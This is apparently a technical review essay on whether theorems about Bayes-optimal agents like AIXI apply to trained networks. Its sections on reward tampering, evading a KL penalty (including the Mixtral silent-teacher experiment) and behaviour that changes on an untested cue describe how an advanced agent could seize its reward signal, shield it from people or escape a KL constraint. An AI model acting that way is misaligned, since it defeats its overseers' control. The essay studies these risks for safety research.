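So far, η has been the excess over the lowest possible expected loss, which assumes unlimited data. Li and Teng also consider a network trained on m sequences. As m grows, the probability that the network's divergence from ξ exceeds the representation and optimisation errors by any fixed amount falls exponentially.

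The expected divergence can still be infinite. Suppose a learner must choose between two models of a fair coin, one that always predicts tails and one that gives heads a probability of 1/4. If all m training tosses land tails, the learner picks the first model, and its loss becomes infinite as soon as a head appears. The probability of drawing such training data is 2⁻ᵐ, which is never zero, so the expected loss is infinite for every m. Li and Teng therefore use squared error, which can't become infinite on a sequence of fixed length. The expected contribution from finite data then also shrinks exponentially.

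This result has little practical value because the exponential rate in the proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. If all binary sequences of length 256 are possible, that probability is at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the guarantee becomes useful only with more than 10¹⁵⁴ training sequences. The networks that matched exact predictors on such sequences trained on far less data, so the proof greatly overstates how much they need.

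Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, obtain a more informative rate for a narrower problem. They study regression with a simplified transformer that gives every example in its context equal attention. Like Li and Teng's identity, their split of the average error has one part for the task's remaining uncertainty and one for the network's distance from the Bayesian prediction. For N training prompts with p examples each and a network with f learned features, the limit on the network's part is roughly

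(error from having only f features) + f/(pN) + 1/N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With f fixed, doubling the number of prompts halves the last two terms. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the network's part of the limit gains a penalty proportional to the distance between the two input distributions. These limits apply to averages over tasks, so a rare task can still do much worse.

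Both finite-data results also assume that test sequences are no longer than those in training. Testing a network on 256 symbols gives η only for that length, and its excess loss may keep growing on longer sequences, as it did for the transformers tested on 1,024 symbols. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem and suggest that networks might continue to learn during use, with the minimum description length principle guiding their updates.

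## Do theorems about ideal agents apply to trained systems?

The case for applying these theorems has three steps. Training rewards a network for being Bayes-optimal on its task distribution. Trained networks come close to that ideal, at least where researchers can calculate it. Theorems about Bayes-optimal agents should therefore hold approximately for trained networks.

The last step works only for some theorems. A result about the average prediction error over the training tasks holds approximately for a network with a small excess log-loss, but a result about one rare task may not. Results about behaviour are even harder to transfer, because two agents can act differently and earn nearly the same reward. In the two-pull example, an agent that always pulls the safe arm earns 1.100, within 1% of the Bayes-optimal 1.108, but it never explores. A near-optimal score is therefore weak evidence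 that a network will do what the ideal agent provably does.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent whose possible tasks are all computable environments. At step k it has a history of actions a, observations o and rewards r. If m is the last step of its life, it chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum on the right runs over every program p that prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ. Each program is a possible environment. Shorter programs have more weight, and any program that contradicts the history is excluded. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima work as in the Bellman equation for planning over beliefs: the sums average over the environment's possible responses, and the maxima pick the best action at each later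 step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the longer one has a probability of 0.2. The left button pays 0.5 under both programs, while the right button pays nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one step remaining, AIXI presses the left button. With n steps remaining, it could press the right button once to learn which program is correct, then keep pressing whichever button pays more. The expected total reward would be 0.6n − 0.4, compared with 0.5n for always pressing the left button, so AIXI tries the right button if more than four steps remain.

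In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter says AIXI is only limit-computable, and so calls it a formal definition rather than an algorithm. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can approach it by revising its answer until it settles, though nobody can tell when it has settled. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. However, for any fixed margin, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward comes within that margin of AIXI's.

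AIXI searches through all possible futures, which a network can't do in one forward pass. Genewein and colleagues describe Self-AIXI, a variant by Catt and co-authors that replaces most of the search with prediction. It keeps a mixture over policies as well as over a class of environments, predicts its own future actions, and picks the action that would earn the most reward if those predictions were correct. Its predictions then adjust to the improved behaviour. Catt and co-authors proved that its expected reward converges to AIXI's in every environment in the class, so in the ideal case an agent that mostly predicts can match one that plans.

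Chess provides some evidence that training can compress planning into a forward pass. The review reports that Ruoss and co-authors trained a transformer on 530 million positions with values from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Without search, the transformer solved 95.4% of the test puzzles. Its tournament rating was 2299, well below the 2711 that Stockfish reached with 50 milliseconds per move.

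### Would an ideal agent take control of its reward?

Some theorems about ideal agents are reassuring, but others are cause for concern. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would try to control the process that delivers its reward.

Suppose a supervisor checks an agent's work every day and sends it a number between 0 and 1 as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards by supposing that reward depends on the quality of the work, or that it depends only on the number that arrives. As long as nobody interferes with the signal, both explanations predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities.

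The agent can separate them by tampering with the signal. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day, and the agent gives the second explanation a probability of only 1%. If that explanation is right, tampering earns 1 every day from then on. If it is wrong, the agent loses one day's reward and goes back to work. With n days left, the test is worthwhile if

0.01n + 0.99 × 0.8(n − 1) > 0.8n,

which holds when n is above 396. The test would also succeed, because the number that arrives is the agent's only information about its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

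The argument holds only if the agent considers the second explanation and gives it a probability that isn't negligible. The agent must also plan far enough ahead to benefit from the test, and the test must not sacrifice much reward. The calculation would change if the supervisor would permanently shut the agent down for tampering. The agent also needs actions that can give it control of the signal, and enough skill to keep that control when people object.

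If the agent gains control, its best remaining strategy is to protect the signal from anything that might interrupt it, including people. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. A short planning horizon would remove the incentive in the example, but would also prevent the agent from doing useful long-term work. Cohen and colleagues also discuss imitation learning, risk aversion and other remedies, and have concerns about all of them.

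For a meta-trained agent, the training tasks take the place of AIXI's programs. If the agent can't alter the reward signal in any of them, tampering can't work under the training mix, and the ideal agent for that mix has no reason to try it. Including tasks where tampering is possible would bring the second explanation into the agent's prior. AIXI's prior already includes it because that prior covers every computable environment. The 2022 argument therefore applies most directly to agents trained on a very broad task distribution, or to networks that generalise as if they had been.

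### Staying close to an imitator

When developers fine-tune a language model on reward, they commonly penalise the KL divergence of the new policy from the original model. The original model imitates human text, so the penalty is supposed to keep the new policy close to what people might do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail even when the original model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

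Part of the problem is that an agent can be close in KL divergence to an imitator of a person without being close to the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 0.001. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.0014 bits, so the imitator is very good by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence to the imitator but infinite divergence to the person. Even an agent that always presses the button at its first chance has a divergence of only about 10 bits to the imitator.

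The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, with a short description, and let U be the reward function that the agent maximises. For every program ν in the imitator's mixture, there is another program ν′ that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a near-optimal policy for U. The description of ν′ is longer by at most

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(c) bits.

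The constant d covers the code for the search and the switch, and the number c sets the search's reward target. Before E happens, the data fit ν and ν′ equally well, so the imitator must assign the switching programs at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. Once E happens, an agent can follow the near-optimal policy from then on with a total divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

If Δ is 40 bits, an agent that may diverge by 0.01 bits per action can make the switch after 4,000 actions, when its total allowed divergence reaches 40 bits. More human demonstrations help very little. They rule out events that have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

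The theorem doesn't prove that the new policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous because the reward function is imperfect, or because the agent can get that reward only by taking control, as in the 2022 argument. Better training wouldn't remove the problem, since the proof applies to the exact Bayesian imitator. An ideal imitator has to remain uncertain about situations for which it has no data, and an agent seeking reward can exploit that uncertainty.

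Limiting total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two policies are, would work even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the imperfect reward, even if the model it must stay close to is a perfect copy of the person.

### The silent teacher

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation while an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the design of the policy guaranteed a total divergence from Mixtral of at most 10 or 20 nats.

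With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only part of the time.

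A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to concentrate on behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model meant to represent that behaviour. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent.

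Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make the agent behave more normally. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. The divergence per token was lower, but the total came mainly from the initial switch. A small average divergence per token can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

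The experiment supports the claim that a policy can defeat the penalty by switching to simple behaviour when the switch itself incurs little penalty. It doesn't test the whole theorem. The simple behaviour in the experiment was silence, whereas the policy in the proof is simple because "maximise the reward" has a short description. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure. The result also doesn't show whether Mixtral treated silence as likely for Bayesian reasons. Language models often continue repetitive patterns, and a badly calibrated model could do so even if the ideal imitator wouldn't.

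The theorem is also hard to apply to a network because the switch happens after an event that has never occurred, where training gives the least reason to expect the network to match ξ. The network might leave the reward-seeking policy with more probability than the theorem requires, or much less.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to that action. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

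Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. If the remaining models give action A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and action B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the imitator takes A with probability 0.2, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.7.

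If α is small enough relative to the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the set forever with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would, so an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. The probability of asking for help falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. However, the proof requires the true model to be in the mixture, and nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large network. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small collection of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

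### Can one network inherit a guarantee for many models?

The pessimistic imitator is safe because it keeps an explicit set of models that includes the true one, and it avoids any action that a model in the set rules out. A trained network has only a single set of weights, and alignment researchers disagree about whether the guarantee could apply to it.

Sceptics argue that gradient descent acts more like a search for the single most probable model than like an average over many. Training several networks from different starting weights may not help, since networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If a model with the wrong goal behaves well throughout training and is simpler than the intended model, training may find it first, even though better weights exist.

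Supporters respond that any effective learning algorithm must be approximately Bayesian in the sense that it learns quickly under some rich prior. They suggest using meta-training to produce the caution directly. A network would train on synthetic environments drawn from a simplicity prior with limited computation, and at each step it could either predict or ask for help. Asking would earn nothing. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, a prediction would earn

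1 − (1 − δ) × max (p / q),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability in the simulator, and the maximum is over all outcomes. With δ = 0.1, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while one that overstates any outcome's probability by more than about 11% earns less than asking for help. The designers could compare the network's score with the best possible one. Testing it in n environments could bring the probability of failure in a new one down to the order of 1/n, which is expensive but possible.

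Sceptics mainly object that a failure may depend on a cue that testers can't produce. A network might behave well until it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Supporters reply that if the real environment comes from the same prior as the synthetic ones, the network can't tell deployment from training. Sceptics doubt this could be true of a useful system, because real text contains dates, news and other clues about when and where the system is running.

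Most of the disagreement is thus about realisability, meaning whether the real environment has a reasonable probability under the training prior. The proof for the explicit set of models makes the same assumption, so needing realisability isn't a reason to prefer that approach. But the explicit set still has an advantage, because its guarantee doesn't depend on finding rare failures by testing.

### What the training tasks leave open

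The argument from ideal agents also requires us to know which ideal agent a network approximates. Because of the task-diversity threshold, we can't determine this from the training set, and a bound that depends on the prior weight w is of little use if we don't know w.

Theorems about ξ also don't cover a network's behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. Broader training leaves fewer such inputs, which is a good reason to train on varied tasks.

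Training tasks can also fail to distinguish the intended goal from another one. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where the exit is always a green door. A policy that looks for exits and a policy that looks for green doors both earn the maximum reward, so both are Bayes-optimal for the training mix. In a maze with a red exit and a green cupboard, the first policy would go to the exit and the second to the cupboard. Adding even a small share of mazes with differently coloured exits makes the green-door policy suboptimal, but if these mazes are rare, it may still earn near-optimal reward in training. Designers also have to think of an unintended goal before they can add tasks that distinguish it from the intended one.

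### Unlucky and manipulative priors

A universal prior doesn't solve these problems, because an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. In the two-button example, suppose the second program takes 22 bits on another machine instead of 12. This raises an ideal predictor's regret bound by 10 bits. But AIXI now tries the right button only if it has more than 4,096 steps remaining. With 1,000 steps remaining, it always presses the left button, and its observations never correct the prior because both programs predict the same reward for that button.

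Leike and Hutter (2015) prove much stronger results of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Because AIXI never deviates, it never sees evidence against this penalty.

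If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the construction uses a margin of 0.01, the environment that punishes deviation keeps a posterior probability of about 99%. The expected value of deviating is then less than 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy whenever the expected value of doing so is above 0.01, even if the policy is to press the same button every day.

They also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior all actions are equally good, as if each action were scrambled with a secret random key. The universal machine that defines the prior is unnatural, since each of its programs has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps. Still, the results rule out a general theorem that changing the universal machine affects AIXI only by a constant.

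An earlier result showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it never takes.

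These constructions are adversarial, and nobody would choose them for meta-training. A designer who controls the task distribution can include tasks that reward exploration. But if every deviation from a routine caused permanent failure in 99% of the training tasks, following the routine would be Bayes-optimal there too. A proof that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore shows that it behaves sensibly only if the task distribution is sensible.

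Paul Christiano raised a different concern about universal priors in 2016. Some short programs might simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that someone was using a universal prior to make important decisions, they could arrange for their universe to output correct predictions until a critical moment and then a false one. Until then, the data would fit their program as well as one that would go on predicting correctly, so their program would keep its share of the posterior.

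This argument is consistent with Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The manipulative program loses weight as soon as its false prediction fails, and the total error stays finite. But one error may be enough for the manipulation to succeed if people act on it at the critical moment. The argument depends on how much prior weight such programs have compared with honest ones, which nobody can calculate.

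This problem has little bearing on the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs, because those programs stop after 1,000 steps and can't simulate a universe. A trained network that behaves well until it meets some cue would be a more practical version of the problem, and it wouldn't require simulated civilisations.

### Traps and environments outside the prior

Learning theorists usually want a guarantee for each environment, not only on average. A common form is a regret bound, which limits how much reward a learner loses relative to an agent that knows the environment. Such bounds are impossible if the environments contain traps, which an agent can't recover from. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to −1 forever, and in another the two are reversed. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets −1 forever in one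 of them. A Bayes-optimal agent still exists for any prior over the two environments, but it can't guarantee low regret in both.

Passwords create a similar difficulty without a permanent trap. An agent searching for an n-digit binary password may need on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, even though the password takes only n bits to describe. So a short description can be enough for fast learning when the task is prediction, but not when the agent has to learn by acting.

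Leike proves that, unlike AIXI, Thompson sampling earns an expected reward that converges to that of the optimal policy in any environment in its class, and that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step also goes to zero. This is relevant to a perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which imitates Thompson sampling. But like AIXI, Thompson sampling is not guaranteed to avoid traps.

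Most of these results also assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's class of hypotheses. An agent with limited computation can only use hypotheses it can evaluate within that limit, but the real world contains people and machines as complicated as the agent itself. Some alignment theorists see this as a reason to develop a new theory of agents before relying on theorems about AIXI.

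One of their approaches uses imprecise probabilities. A hypothesis specifies only part of the environment, and the agent plans for the worst case among all the environments that fit it. The agent can then have a guarantee even if none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. The same theorists think that deep learning may already use a suitable prior, with a bias towards explanations that are simple and take little computation, but nobody has a rigorous theory of that prior.

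### Agents inside their environment

AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. That assumption isn't safe for a program running on a real computer, because someone can edit, copy or switch off the program.

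They study the obvious alternative, a universal mixture that treats the agent's actions as part of the same sequence as its observations. The agent, Joint AIXI, predicts the next observation e after history h and action a by

ξ(e | ha) = ξ(hae) / ξ(ha).

A program can approximate both probabilities on the right from below, getting closer with more computation. But as its estimate of the denominator rises, its estimate of the ratio is pushed down, so the program can't approximate the ratio in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the resulting environment therefore falls outside the class of probabilities that can be approximated from below, which is the class used for the mixture.

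The guarantees also get weaker. Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a source in the class produces the whole sequence, but here the agent chooses the actions, and the agent isn't in that class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI can then fail to learn some sequences. They present joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, not as a proposed design.

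The same problem arises when two Bayesian agents model each other, because each needs a prior that gives some weight to the other's actual policy. Leike calls this the grain of truth problem and constructs a large, limit-computable class of policies that solves it. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no agent could gain much by changing its own policy. This result assumes that all the agents belong to the class.

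Meta-training normally builds in AIXI's boundary between agent and environment as well. The simulator receives the network's actions and returns observations and rewards, but it can't change the weights or read the memory. If this holds in every training task, the ideal agent for those tasks assigns zero probability to environments that can modify it. Designers could add tasks in which the environment copies, interrupts or alters the agent. They would then have to specify what happens to the reward after such a change, and the optimal behaviour would depend on that choice.

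### Training for caution

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only expected reward, which may not be what people want in a safety-critical setting. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* describes ways to train agents that are also sensitive to risk and ambiguity. These methods keep the ordinary meta-training loop but change the process that generates the agent's experience. In standard decision-making experiments, the trained agents became sensitive to both risk and ambiguity.

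Changing the experience an agent is trained on can make it avoid risk. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1.2 or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 0.6. A Bayes-optimal agent picks the risky option. If the simulator makes the bad outcome occur 60% of the time during training, the risky option averages only 0.48 and the agent learns to avoid it. If the outcomes are equally likely when the agent is deployed, it gets 0.1 less per choice on average in return for a certain reward.

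Training an agent to avoid ambiguity requires a different manipulation. A Bayes-optimal agent with one draw left is indifferent between a box in which exactly half the tickets win and a box whose share of winning tickets is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To make the agent prefer the first box, a simulator could make outcomes worse only when the agent has little information about the task. The agent would then be cautious in unfamiliar tasks and take more risks as it learned about them.

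An agent trained in this way is still Bayes-optimal for the manipulated experience, so the argument about training objectives still applies to it. Theorems about the ideal agent for the original tasks no longer describe it, including the warnings that depend on maximising expected reward. The agent has learned to recognise only the kinds of uncertainty that occurred in training, so its caution, like the rest of its behaviour, might fail completely in a situation unlike any of its training tasks.
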